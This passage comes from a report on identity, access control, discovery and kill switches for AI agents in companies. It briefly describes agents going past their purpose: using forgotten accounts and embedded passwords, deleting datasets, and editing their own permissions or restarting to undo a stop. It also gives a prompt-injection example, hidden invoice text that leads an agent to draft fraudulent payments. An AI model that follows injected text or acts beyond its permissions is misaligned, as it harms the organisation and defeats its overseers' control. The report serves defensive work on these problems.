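The identity provider is not involved after step 5, so withdrawing access there stops new grants, but existing tokens keep working until they expire. In the draft's examples, the access token lasts a full day. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* suggests that administrators set much shorter lifetimes, which don't inconvenience employees because renewal happens without them. The draft also advises the outside service not to issue a refresh token, so that the application must return to the identity provider when its grant expires.

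Cross App Access has a gap for agents, because the grant names the clerk and the application but need not name the agent. An application may include a token in its request that identifies an agent, but Parecki and colleagues leave future specifications to define what that token means. They also warn that the application's identity should not be used in place of the acting party's. If the wholesaler runs ten agents inside one product, the delivery service may receive only the clerk's and the product's identities in all ten cases. The administrator could stop the product but might be unable to stop one agent.

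The method also requires a user. For a night run, the identity provider may accept a refresh token from an earlier login, and the record will then again name the absent clerk. The draft recommends the method only for applications that can securely store their own secret. Programs that can't, including many that run on an employee's laptop, should keep asking the user for permission.

The underlying standard is unfinished. The fourth revision of the draft, from May 2026, reached its stated expiry date on 22 November. IETF drafts expire after six months unless a new version replaces them, so this does not mean that the working group has dropped it. Products already depend on the draft. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced on 18 June that the MCP extension built on it was stable, and InfoQ (2026) reported that the extension is meant to replace consent prompts for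 each server with a single login. The IETF text can still change, so adopters may have to update their implementations.

Okta was the only identity provider at launch. Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code supported the extension as clients, and the first servers came from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. WorkOS, a company that sells login software to developers, later listed Datadog, Notion and Slack among the services available in Claude. These are widely used business tools, but they are a tiny fraction of all MCP servers. If a wholesaler's delivery service has not adopted the extension, the wholesaler relies on the clerk's consent instead.

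### When one agent calls another

The invoice agent may hand each supplier to a sub-agent, and a sub-agent may send a delivery note written in Polish to an outside translation agent. Each of them needs some access. The simplest method is to pass the same token down the line, and its effect is easy to see when the rights stand side by side:

| Who is acting | Rights if everyone passes on the same token | Rights if each passes on only what the next needs |
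|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Invoice mailbox, orders, payment drafts, delivery notes | Invoice mailbox, orders, payment drafts, delivery notes |
| Sub-agent for one supplier | The same | That supplier's orders and delivery notes |
| Translation agent | The same | One delivery note |

In the middle column, a company that translates a page of text could draft payments, and so could anyone who hid instructions on that page. In the right-hand column, the worst they could do is misuse one delivery note. Each step should have only the rights that it needs and that the previous step also had, so that authority never grows along the chain.

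Token exchange can achieve this if each agent trades its token for a narrower one before calling the next agent. However, the identity provider has to enforce the narrowing, and it needs information about what access the next step requires. Some token formats, such as macaroons, suit long chains better because the holder can add restrictions without contacting the issuer. But the receiving system has to support the format, and most business software does not.

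Transaction tokens, a specification from the IETF's OAuth working group, help protect calls among a company's own systems. Suppose the accounting system receives a request to draft a payment of £400 and passes it through four internal services. Normally the original access token goes with it, and a compromised service could use that token for another payment. With transaction tokens, the system that first receives the request swaps the access token for a signed token that lasts minutes or less. The new token identifies the transaction, the clerk and details such as the amount, and each service checks it before acting. A compromised service cannot raise the amount or change whose request it is without breaking the signature.

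This works inside one company, where every service trusts the same issuer. An individual draft would add fields for the agent and for the person who set it to work, so that services later in the chain could still record both.

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster, 2026), a draft in its fourteenth revision as of June 2026, describes the method used between companies. The same exchange takes place every time a request crosses from one organisation's systems to another's. Cross App Access builds on this method and adds the condition that no one may present a grant issued for one outside service at another. The translation agent would therefore need a grant of its own, from an identity provider that its authorisation server trusts. But the identity provider issues a grant only to the application for which it made the clerk's assertion, and the delivery service cannot reuse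 an assertion addressed to the wholesaler's agent. If the delivery service calls the translation agent itself, it has to obtain authority in some other way, and the request may then no longer be traceable to the clerk.

The drafts on agent identity would at least make the chain readable. McGuinness's actor profile, described earlier, is meant to provide one way of naming the acting party in every type of token. It could fill the gap left by Parecki and colleagues, who include McGuinness. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have one lasting identifier, which would let an investigator match entries in different companies' logs.

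Neither draft settles how much authority an agent should pass on to a sub-agent. A developer can write down what a fixed sub-agent needs, but when a model creates a sub-agent partway through a task, it also defines the sub-agent's task, and a request such as "find out why this delivery was short" must then be translated into scopes. A manipulated model could request too much access if it chose the scopes itself, while a person choosing them for forty sub-agents would be interrupted forty times. A fixed ceiling for all sub-agents of the invoice agent, such as reading orders and delivery notes but never drafting payments, avoids both problems but is less flexible. Revocation across the chain is also unsolved, because exchanged tokens can outlive the original.

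### What the directories see

An administrator who wants one list of the company's agents will probably look to a vendor's directory. Microsoft has two related products, which do not cover exactly the same agents. Entra Agent ID holds the identities, and Agent 365, which became generally available on 1 May (Microsoft, 2026), is a registry and control panel for agents from several sources.

Microsoft states that Agent 365 automatically picks up agents built in Foundry, Copilot Studio or the Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Older Copilot Studio agents may lack an Entra identity, and Entra Diff reports that Microsoft began migrating these automatically in September 2026. Microsoft's registry sync, a preview feature, covers agents on Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie, but an administrator has to set up each connection with credentials for the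 other platform. Developers must enrol agents they wrote themselves and host elsewhere.

Administrators have less control over a synced agent than a native one. Registry sync copies an agent's description into the registry, but the agent keeps using the credentials its own platform gave it. Microsoft lets administrators act on synced agents only where the other platform supports it, and deletion was the first action available. Syncing is useful for an inventory, but administrators must still go to Amazon to reduce an Amazon agent's permissions.

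Even native agents are not uniformly controlled. Conditional Access, the Entra feature that sets conditions for issuing tokens, applies its rules to the subject of the token. According to Entra Diff, rules aimed at agent identities do not cover an agent acting on behalf of a user, because the user is then the subject. If the wholesaler writes a rule that blocks the invoice agent from the mailbox, it applies at night, when the agent uses its own identity, but not by day, when the agent works for the clerk. The wholesaler needs a second rule for the daytime case. The activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, also list agent identities as ordinary applications, so an investigator has to combine these logs with the login records to tell which were agents.

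Okta has no dominant agent-building platform of its own, so its directory depends more on registration. An administrator enters an agent with a human owner or imports it from a connected platform. Without that step, Okta can observe only the traffic that passes through it, including logins and requests for Cross App Access grants. Okta presents Cross App Access as a way to give MCP the authorisation that large companies need. For a company whose staff connect Claude to many outside tools, this view of traffic may be more valuable than a list of agents. It shows which application is making the request, with the limits described above.

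On AWS and Google Cloud, how an agent gets an identity depends on where it runs. AWS automatically creates an identity for each agent a company runs on its AgentCore Runtime service, but a developer has to create one for an agent that runs elsewhere. Google Cloud can give agents on its own agent platform an identity that follows the SPIFFE standard. Agents that run elsewhere can obtain Google credentials through workload identity federation, in which an administrator configures Google Cloud to trust identity documents from another issuer.

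| Directory | What it sees by itself | What someone must connect by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID and Agent 365 | Agents built in Foundry, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder | Other platforms through registry sync; agents the company wrote and hosts itself |
| Okta | Logins and grant requests that pass through Okta | Each agent or agent platform; the policy for each connection between applications |
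| AWS | Agents on AgentCore Runtime | Agents hosted anywhere else |
| Google Cloud | Agents on Google's agent platform | Agents hosted anywhere else, through federation |

If the wholesaler built its invoice agent on Amazon's platform, connected it to Agent 365 and let it reach the delivery service through Okta, the agent would appear in all three systems under different identifiers, and each system would have different controls over it. The wholesaler should record in the agent's registration which system issues its credentials, because the owner will have to retire it there.

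## Partial coverage and unmanaged agents

Coverage is the share of an organisation's agents that a given identity control applies to, so each control has its own coverage figure. A company that describes 80% of its agents as covered may mean that it has a list of them, or that it can switch them off. A directory can list an agent without controlling it, and unlisted agents can run for months.

### Five tests

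Five yes-or-no tests separate these meanings:

1. Known: the agent appears on a list that the organisation keeps.
2. Owner: a named person who still works there answers for the agent.
3. Own identity: a directory holds an entry for this agent alone.
4. Policy: a central system decides what the agent may reach, using rules written for the agent or for the software it runs on.
5. Stop: one action in one place ends the agent's access to every system it uses.

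Here is how some of the wholesaler's agents might score:

| Agent | Known | Owner | Own identity | Policy | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent, enrolled in Entra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same agent, after a developer gives it an API key for an old stock system | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Price-list agent, using its server's identity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with everything else that uses that identity |
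| Contract-search agent on Amazon's platform, copied into Microsoft's registry | Yes | Yes | At Amazon only | No | Only if Amazon's platform supports it |
| Browser agent working in the clerk's logged-in session | No | No | No | No | Only by disabling the clerk's account |

An agent can fail one test and still pass another. The price-list agent has no identity of its own, yet an administrator can stop it. The wholesaler could cut off the browser agent's access by disabling the clerk's account, but nobody would think to do so because nobody knows the agent exists.

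An agent passes the policy and stop tests only if every credential it holds passes them. One extra API key is enough to make an agent fail both, so coverage can fall in a month when the company adds no agents. An unmanaged agent is one that has no entry in the organisation's identity systems, or whose access those systems do not govern. The contract-search agent is therefore unmanaged from the wholesaler's side, even though it has an owner and is on the list.

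### How agents end up outside IAM

A coding agent on a developer's laptop has no entry of its own in the identity provider. Microsoft notes that local agents run with the user's permissions and can reach the files, tools and services available on the device. When the agent changes code or runs a command on a cloud server, the action is logged under the developer's name. The agent therefore fails the own-identity test, and it fails the policy test for the same reason, since only the developer's rules apply to it. It does have an obvious owner. Disabling the developer's account stops part of the agent's work, but an API key in a file on the laptop still works because the service that accepts it doesn't check with the identity provider.

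Employees also approve connections themselves. Suppose the clerk finds an outside agent that summarises email and approves its OAuth consent screen. The agent runs on its supplier's computers and may hold a refresh token, so it can keep reading the mailbox after the clerk shuts the laptop. If the wholesaler's identity provider issued the token, the provider has a record of the consent, and an administrator can revoke it there. If the clerk connected the agent to the delivery service instead, or used a personal account, the wholesaler may have no record. These agents mostly fail the owner test, because no one has made the clerk responsible for what the agent does after the clerk approves it.

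Other agents arrive inside software the company has already bought. In a routine update, the supplier of the wholesaler's customer-service system might add an agent that drafts replies and issues small refunds. No employee built or connected it, so it has no owner unless someone appoints one. It works inside the supplier's product with access the product already had. The identity provider checks the staff who log in to the product, but not what the agent does there, so the agent fails the policy test. The only switch is in the supplier's settings. Microsoft's registry lists Microsoft's own agents and those of outside partners, but only if they are integrated with Microsoft 365 Copilot, so the refund agent would not be on it.

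No-code tools let staff outside the IT department build agents. In an example from Microsoft (2026), someone on a support team builds a help desk agent and connects it to a company database through an MCP tool. The builder decides that the agent needs no login because only colleagues will use it. No alert or review follows. This simple agent has more than half of the ten common configuration mistakes that Microsoft lists.

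Another mistake on the list is running an agent on its maker's login. Everyone who uses the agent then gets the maker's permissions, which is an example of Hardy's confused deputy. Copilot Studio uses each user's own credentials by default and warns makers who change this. Some makers also paste an API key or password into the agent's definition, where other people may be able to read it. A no-code agent usually passes the known and owner tests because the platform lists it and records who made it. It may also have its own identity in Entra, but it fails the policy test if its tools use the maker's login or a pasted key instead.

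When the maker leaves the company, the agent fails the owner test too. Microsoft calls such agents orphaned, and warns that they escape the normal review cycle and may keep serving users and reading data with outdated logic. An agent that used the maker's login breaks when the company disables the account, and somebody then notices it, but an agent with its own key keeps running. Entra passes sponsorship to a departing sponsor's manager, but this helps only agents that have a sponsor in Entra. In the Microsoft 365 admin centre, an administrator can give a shared agent a new owner, but Microsoft supports this only for agents made with Agent Builder or Copilot Studio. A published agent can still do harm after people stop using it, because anyone with access can still call it.

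Agents started by other agents can fail every test. The invoice agent's forty sub-agents may last a few minutes and share one token, so no list or directory includes them. Cutting off the parent may stop them, but exchanged tokens can outlive the original, as described earlier.

What an agent leaves behind can last longer than a sub-agent. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, point out that a coding agent can write and schedule scripts, install packages and start MCP servers, all with its user's rights and without anyone's approval. Some of these creations call a language model themselves and can create more. Canale and Soulis describe the growth with a simple equation:

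X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

- X(t) is the number of unapproved creations in month t: scripts, automations, MCP servers and so on.
- δ is the share that the organisation retires, or that people abandon, each month.
- φ is the share that are agents in their own right, and σ is the number of new creations each of those produces a month.
- A(t) is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent, and ρ is the number of creations each of them adds a month.

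If σφ is smaller than δ, the total levels off. If σφ is larger, the total grows exponentially, however few employees take part. In one of the paper's illustrations, σφ is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, so the total grows by 5% a month on top of whatever employees add, and doubles in about 14 months. Raising δ to 0.15 makes the total level off at ρ / (δ − σφ), which is still ten creations per employee when ρ is 0.5.

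Canale and Soulis chose these values to show how the equation behaves. They know of no measurement of σ and do not claim that any organisation is past the threshold. In their model, deliberate retirement helps hold the total down, but an organisation cannot deliberately retire something it has not found.

### The shortcuts behind unmanaged agents

Many of these agents got their access through a shortcut that identity specialists have warned about for decades. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, uses public comments on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues to describe how early agent projects repeat old mistakes.

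One is credential sharing. People commonly give agents their own personal or work passwords so that the agents can reach data and applications. An agent using a borrowed password fails the own-identity test, and the organisation cannot establish who did what. Fisher and Galluzzo consider this most serious for actions that a party must not be able to deny later, such as financial transactions and sharing health information.

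Long-lived API keys and tokens are often the fastest way to get a trial agent working. They usually give access to the whole service instead of only the part the agent needs, and they tend to be left unprotected in settings files, notes and logs. Fisher and Galluzzo note that many organisations deploy short-lived agents without realising that their credentials should be equally short-lived. A forgotten key can therefore still work after its agent is gone. An agent that relies on a long-lived key fails the policy and stop tests unless the organisation has put a gateway in front of the service.

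Broad access is a different fault, because an agent can have it and still pass all five tests. The wholesaler could give the invoice agent its own identity, a sponsor and ten-minute tokens, and also permission to delete the entire ledger. Coverage figures count the agents that a control reaches, so they do not measure whether anyone set the control sensibly.

NIST warns that moving to modern authorisation systems does not automatically solve this problem, since broad roles often survive the move. An agent pursuing a loosely worded goal may try several approaches, use tools or data nobody expected, and in the worst case delete a whole dataset. Even a tightly restricted agent may gain more access by finding a software flaw or a forgotten credential. Help Net Security's *Orchid Security targets AI agent risk with drift detection and kill switches* (2026) reports the same argument from Orchid,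 which sells identity tools. Orchid says agents can exceed their purpose without breaking any control, by using old accounts and embedded passwords left in a company's systems. A forgotten, unmanaged account therefore becomes a larger risk once agents are searching for ways to finish a task.

NIST also criticises running agents under local user accounts, the usual arrangement for coding agents. This lets the agent impersonate the user, makes it hard to keep a central record of agents, and tempts developers to store fixed credentials in local files. Fisher and Galluzzo nonetheless expect local agents to persist because they are convenient and many developers prefer working locally.

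Fisher and Galluzzo attribute these habits mainly to pressure to move quickly, because executives want to show a return on their AI spending and staff want results. *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a survey commissioned by Okta, asked employees who had used AI tools without approval why they did so. Of these, 80% found their own accounts easier, 78% said their team already used the tool and considered it normal, and 57% found the approval process too slow or difficult. The survey covers AI tools in general, and Okta sells products that address the problem it describes. Even so, only 6% did not know that they needed approval, so reminding staff of the rules would probably change little.

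Cost and effort also discourage employees from enrolling agents. Creating an API key usually costs nothing, whereas enrolling an agent may require licences, a registration form and an administrator's time. The employee who wants the agent has to deal with this upfront, while the company benefits later, if something goes wrong.

Ownership is often unclear. If a support team builds an agent, IT runs its platform and finance pays for the model, each may assume that another department has enrolled the agent. Security staff may also be unable to keep up. In September 2026 the NCSC said that unapproved AI use would probably persist because employees adopt services faster than organisations can assess them and offer alternatives, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

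### How organisations find agents

An organisation that wants a fuller list has to look in several places, because each source records only certain kinds of agent.

Consent logs record each time a user or administrator gave an application access to company data. Each entry lists the application, the user and the scopes, so the logs show both that an agent exists and what it can reach. DQ Channels' *Okta launches Agent Discovery in ISPM to combat shadow AI risks* describes a product that combines these consents with signals from browsers such as Chrome to map which AI tools connect to which sources of company data. The browser signals can help detect consents that a user gives at an outside service, but only in browsers the company manages.

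Consent logs miss agents that never ask for consent, such as those that use an API key, a service account or a developer's existing login. The logs also list applications, not agents, and an application may contain several agents or none, so someone has to judge whether an unfamiliar name is an agent or, for example, a calendar tool.

Some device scans look for known agent products on employees' computers. Microsoft publishes a list of the products that Defender, its security software, recognises on a device, including Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Desktop. In June, Microsoft (2026) put the total at more than 25 types of agents and MCP servers on managed Windows and macOS devices. The scan covers only devices enrolled in Defender, so it misses a contractor's own laptop and any agent that runs entirely on an outside supplier's servers. It also requires a particular licence and is not available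 in Microsoft's separate clouds for governments.

A list of products also misses home-made agents. Canale and Soulis compared the traces two agents left on one Windows computer. They looked for six kinds of evidence: the program's name and publisher, running processes, network connections, installation records, settings and history. Claude Code left all six. A short home-made Python script that behaved the same way left two: a connection to Anthropic's servers and a command-line process it had started. Both disappeared once the script stopped.

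Detecting agents by their behaviour instead of by product name is unreliable. An agent typically keeps a connection to a remote service open and runs commands, but so does an ordinary program that installs software packages. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they act identically except for the service they contact, such as a language model or a package index. In their test, two rules based only on behaviour flagged every non-agent twin as an agent. Their open-source detector, which also checks whether the remote service belongs to an AI provider, flagged none of these twins and found every agent in most runs.

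The test was small, and the developers were testing their own tool. They ran it five times on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, 3 AI components and 9 ordinary workloads. They reported that a scan caught an intermittently active agent about one time in three. The detector also missed very short-lived agents and agents inside a Linux environment on the Windows machine, and it could not recognise a model service reached through an undeclared relay.

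Network logs show which outside services the company's computers contact, and a proxy that carries staff traffic can match those services against a catalogue of AI providers. Canale and Soulis list several limits. The log records the connection but not the program that opened it, so an approved application and an unapproved script that use the same provider look alike. Laptops are often off the company network. A model running on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic. Newer encryption can hide the name of the site. A service missing from the catalogue goes undetected, and this limit applies even to Microsoft's catalogue of more than 31,000 applications.

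Gateway logs are more detailed. If the company routes its agents' tool calls through its own gateway, the log can record each call and the agent that made it. But the log covers only agents that somebody has configured to use the gateway, so it is nearly useless for finding agents the company doesn't know about.

Code and secret scans search program repositories and settings files for agent software, MCP settings and API keys. Help Net Security's *C1 adds shadow AI discovery to its identity governance platform* (2026) describes a commercial version that searches devices for MCP settings and plain-text API tokens, and uses cloud connectors to flag long-lived keys and agents without owners. Code scans can also find things that a device scan misses. The detector that Canale and Soulis tested reads MCP settings in the user's own profile but not those stored inside individual projects, which a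 search of the company's repositories could find. However, a scan that finds a key in a file cannot establish whether an agent or an ordinary script uses it. Code scans also miss agents that staff built without code. For those made in Copilot Studio, Microsoft provides a separate query that security staff can run in Defender to find embedded credentials.

Invoices from model providers, cloud bills and employees' expense claims are easy to overlook, but they can reveal that a department is paying for a service IT does not know about. They do not show how many agents a payment covers, since fifty agents can share one provider account. They also miss free services, personal subscriptions and agents included in a licence the company already pays for. Missing free services is a serious gap because they are widely used. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which free public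 AI tools were more common at work than employer-provided tools (70% against 42%).

Organisations can also ask staff which agents they use. The NCSC advises a no-blame approach to staff who have adopted unapproved technology, because punishing one person makes colleagues less willing to admit what they use. Asking might be the only way to find out about a script that its author runs once a month.

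### Estimating the agents nobody has found

Suppose the wholesaler belongs to a larger group of companies, and the group's security team compares two of these sources. It finds 180 agents in consent logs and 150 in device scans. Ninety agents appear in both, so the team knows of 180 + 150 − 90 = 240 agents.

The overlap also gives some idea of how many agents the team has missed. Device scans found 90 of the 180 agents in the consent logs, which is half. If device scans find half of all agents, then the 150 they found must be half of the total, and the total is 300. This is capture-recapture, a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies the same formula to two registers of deaths:

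N = (N_A × N_B) / N_AB = (180 × 150) / 90 = 300

N_A and N_B are the numbers in each source, and N_AB is the number in both. Some 60 agents are probably on neither list.

The estimate changes every coverage figure. The table shows the results of the team's five tests on the 240 agents it found. All the numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that none of the 60 missing agents passes any test.

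| Test | Agents that pass | Share of 240 known agents | Share of 300 estimated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 240 | 100% | 80% |
| Owner | 144 | 60% | 48% |
| Own identity | 96 | 40% | 32% |
| Policy | 60 | 25% | 20% |
| Stop | 45 | 19% | 15% |

Any company that divides by its known agents scores 100% on the known test, so that figure is useless. Dividing by known agents also distorts the other rows, though less obviously. If the team searches harder and finds 30 more agents, none of which it can stop centrally, its stop coverage falls from 19% of known agents to 17%. A company that searches carefully can therefore report lower coverage than one that does not search.

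There is good evidence that such an estimate is more accurate than a simple count. *Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation* (Zander, Andrew and Armitage, 2017) used more advanced versions of the method to estimate how many internet addresses were in use. On small networks where the true number was known, the estimates were much closer to it than the count from the combined lists. But the two-source formula depends on assumptions that are unlikely to hold for agents.

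It assumes, for instance, that every agent has the same chance of appearing on a list. Suppose the group has 600 agents. Of these, 200 are easy to find, such as well-known desktop products that staff connected to their work accounts, and 400 are hard to find, such as home-made scripts that use API keys. Consent logs catch 80% of the easy agents and 5% of the hard ones. Device scans catch 55% of the easy agents and 10% of the hard ones.

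| | Easy to find | Hard to find | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really exist | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| In consent logs | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| In device scans | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| In both | 88 | 2 | 90 |

The security team has only the last column, without its top number, and the rest of that column is the same as in the first example. The formula therefore gives 300 again, half the true total of 600. The two methods did not influence each other, but an agent in the consent logs is probably easy to find, so a device scan is likely to find it too. The resulting large overlap makes both methods look more thorough than they are. The 45 agents that the team can stop centrally are 7.5% of the total, not the 15% that the estimate implies.

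Epidemiologists know this bias from disease registers. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* explains that if cases on one list are more likely to be on the other, the estimated total is too small and reporting looks more complete than it is. An organisation that overlooks the same link between its lists of agents will overstate its coverage.

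Other errors push the estimate up. If consent logs mainly record agents on suppliers' servers and device scans mainly find agents on laptops, the overlap will be small for that reason alone, and the estimate will be too high. Poor matching also raises the estimate. Defender counts each combination of user, device and type of agent as one agent, so Claude Code in 15 project folders is one entry, whereas a consent log may list one application for a hundred users. If the team fails to match 15 of the 90 shared agents, the overlap shrinks to 75 and the estimate rises to 360.

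False alarms also inflate the estimate. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that used hospital records, gives a correction for false alarms that appear in only one list, which is to multiply the estimate by the share of that list's entries that are genuine. If a fifth of the device-scan entries were plain chat programs and none of those were in the consent logs, the estimate would drop from 300 to 240.

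The formula also assumes that both lists cover the same population. If agents come and go daily, a year of consent logs and one afternoon's device scan cover different populations. The team should use the same period for both lists, and perhaps leave out sub-agents that last only minutes.

A third list lets the team check some of this. Suppose code and secret scans turn up 100 agents, 60 of which are also in the consent logs and 50 in the device scans. If those two lists were unrelated, about 30 agents (60% of 50) should be in both. If 45 are in both, the lists overlap more than chance would predict, and the estimate of 300 is probably too low. The French review strongly recommends at least three sources for this reason, although only one of the nine capture-recapture studies it examined used three. With three lists, statistical models can allow for the connection between them.

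Adding more lists does not help with agents that cannot appear on any of them. Zander and colleagues exclude such cases from their estimate, for example a printer behind a firewall that never contacts the internet or responds to signals from it. The refund agent in the customer-service system is in much the same position because it doesn't ask for consent, run on a company device or use the company's code, and it may add nothing to the bill.

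## What a kill switch for an agent consists of

A kill switch is a prepared means of stopping an agent from acting. Staff know beforehand where the control is, who may use it and what it cuts off. Without one, they can stop almost any agent eventually by switching off a server or telephoning each supplier, but the agent may do a lot of damage in the meantime. A kill switch is central if one action in one place stops the agent in every system it uses.

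### Stopping, pausing, undoing and restricting

Suppose hidden text in an invoice leads the invoice agent to draft payments to a fraudster's bank account. If the wholesaler uses its kill switch, the agent drafts nothing more, but the existing drafts stay in the accounting system. Removing them is a rollback, a separate job that needs a record of what the agent did. A rollback alone would not help for long, because the agent could draft the same payments again.

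A pause stops the agent but keeps its task list and memory so it can continue later. This suits a false alarm but is risky after a real attack, because the agent may resume with the attacker's input, such as a malicious invoice, still in its memory. *Agent Lifecycle*, documentation from the software vendor GDP Labs, distinguishes suspension, which administrators can reverse, from permanent revocation. The vendor calls revocation the kill switch, but after either action the agent's existing tokens stay valid until they expire.

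Reducing an agent's rights leaves it running with less access. The wholesaler could withdraw the agent's permission to draft payments and let it keep matching invoices to orders. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* describes such a control in Snowflake's cloud database. When a session policy applies the limit, the database evaluates it on every request, so an administrator's change takes effect at the agent's next request, even in a session already open. Within that database, this can work faster than disabling the agent's identity.

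### Six places to stop an agent

An agent needs a running program, a model, an identity, valid tokens, a route to its tools and systems that accept its calls. An administrator can cut it off at any of these points, and each cut leaves something running:

| Where | What the administrator does | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Ends the host program | The agent's loop of model calls and tool calls | Sub-agents on other machines, jobs the agent scheduled, a program that restarts the host |
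| Model access | Blocks the agent at the model provider or at a proxy in front of it | The agent's choice of next steps | Calls already sent, scripts that need no model, an agent with a second route to a model |
| Identity | Disables the agent's entry at the identity provider | New tokens | Existing tokens, API keys, accounts at other companies |
| Tokens | Revokes the tokens the agent holds | Calls with those tokens, once each service knows | An agent that can still obtain new tokens |
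| Gateway | Blocks the agent's calls on their way to its tools | Every later call through that gateway | Calls that take another route |
| Systems acted on | Removes the agent's account or rights in, say, the accounting system | Later calls to that system, if it checks its own records | The agent's work everywhere else |

Ending the process may be the most complete way to stop a simple agent on the company's own server. But the wholesaler cannot end a process on a supplier's computers, and any credentials the agent stored in files still work for whoever copies them. If several agents share one program, ending it stops all of them.

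Cutting off the model would stop the invoice agent from choosing another step, but it would not stop a script that a coding agent might have written last week to run every night.

The administrator should disable the invoice agent's identity before revoking its tokens. If the administrator revokes the access token first, the host can use its refresh token to get another. Wherever an organisation puts the switch, it has to be outside the agent's reach, because an agent that can edit its own permissions, restart its own process or change the gateway's settings could undo the stop.

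### Why a disabled identity can keep working

Disabling an identity prevents the identity provider from issuing new tokens, but it does not address tokens already issued. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities*, a disabled agent identity can no longer receive tokens or authenticate, but its entry and details stay in the directory.

Suppose the invoice agent receives a one-hour signed access token at 10:00, and an administrator disables the agent at 10:05. The accounting system can check the token without contacting the identity provider, so it may keep accepting the agent's calls until 11:00.

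Employees' accounts have the same problem. Microsoft gives the example of Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, where web tokens generally last an hour. Without a faster mechanism, the service may take up to an hour to detect a deleted account. According to Microsoft's *Agent ID*, Entra re-evaluates its access policies each time an application requests a token, which typically happens when the old one expires. A policy that blocks an agent therefore takes effect with the same delay.

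Three standards address the problem. They differ in who sends the message and when.

**Revocation.** *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), published by the IETF as RFC 7009, defines how a program cancels a token it no longer needs. The program sends the token and its own credentials to the authorisation server, which checks that it issued the token to that program and then invalidates it. Servers must support this for refresh tokens and should support it for access tokens. When a program revokes a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also revoke those that came from the same grant.

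OAuth token revocation was designed for a cooperating program, such as one whose user logs out or uninstalls it. A program can revoke only its own tokens, so the method is of little use against an agent that will not cooperate. An administrator would normally use the identity provider's own controls instead. Either way, the authorisation server records the token as revoked, but a service that checks signatures locally is not notified. In 2013, Lodderstedt and colleagues noted that revoking such tokens immediately would need a further exchange between the server and the service, which had not yet been standardised. They suggested using short-lived tokens instead.

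**Introspection.** *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015, RFC 7662) lets a service check whether a token is active. When the agent presents a token, the accounting system sends it to the authorisation server, which replies that it is active or inactive. An active reply can include the user, the scopes and the expiry time. An inactive reply should contain nothing else, not even the reason, so that outsiders cannot learn about the server from it.

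If the accounting system checks on every call whether the agent's token is still valid, a revocation takes effect at the agent's next call. However, 500 agents each making 20 calls a minute would generate 10,000 queries a minute. A service can reduce this traffic by caching each reply, but it will then accept a revoked token until the cached reply expires. With a five-minute cache, an agent at that rate could make up to 100 more calls. Richer leaves the cache duration to each organisation and notes that highly sensitive environments can turn caching off.

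With event signals, the identity provider tells services when something changes. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three specifications for this as final in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework defines how systems deliver security events to one another, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines session events, and the third covers changes to account security.

For the invoice agent, the sequence would be:

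1. The accounting system registers with the identity provider for a stream of events.
2. An administrator ends the agent's session at the identity provider.
3. The identity provider signs a "session revoked" event that names the agent, its session or both, and can add who ended the session and why.
4. The identity provider pushes the event to the accounting system, or the accounting system collects it the next time it checks for news.
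5. The accounting system finds the matching session and refuses further calls, although the token has not expired.

Besides session events, Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025) define events in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) for a changed credential, a device that no longer meets company rules and a change in assessed risk. They intend the profile for "human or robotic users", but did not design it specifically for agents. *Call notes* from the OpenID Foundation's working group (2025) show members still discussing how to apply CAEP to agents, including how an event should identify both the agent and the person it was working for.

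Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes an older draft standard for a token revocation list, which services would have downloaded regularly to learn which tokens to refuse. The draft expired, and no standards body adopted it.

### How far the signals reach

Event signals work only where both sides support them. *Continuous access evaluation* describes Microsoft's version, which is based on CAEP. Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes while an event spreads. Support varies by product. Within Power Platform, its tools for building business applications, Microsoft lists only the Dataverse database as supporting the signals.

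The signals also reach supported software identities whose program requests the capability, according to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026), an article on Microsoft's updated guidance. An agent whose developer did not request it still loses access only after the ordinary delay.

Buying products that conform to a common profile does not yet guarantee that they can end an agent's sessions. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft from July, defines three uses: ending sessions, reporting changed credentials and reporting devices that break company rules. A product needs to support only one of the three, so it could conform without ever acting on a "session revoked" event. The profile is also not yet final. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability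 Profile Final Specification* (2026), changes were to be discussed on 15 September, and the review and voting periods would need new dates.

Where signals do work, Microsoft issues longer tokens. Graslie reports in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that these last up to 28 hours, compared with a default of one hour for programs that cannot handle the signals. Graslie argues that the long token is safer because an administrator can end it at any moment. That is right as long as the signal arrives, but if it doesn't, the agent could keep its access for more than a day.

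### The exposure window

The time between an agent's first wrong action and its last has four parts:

exposure window = detection + decision + propagation + remaining token life

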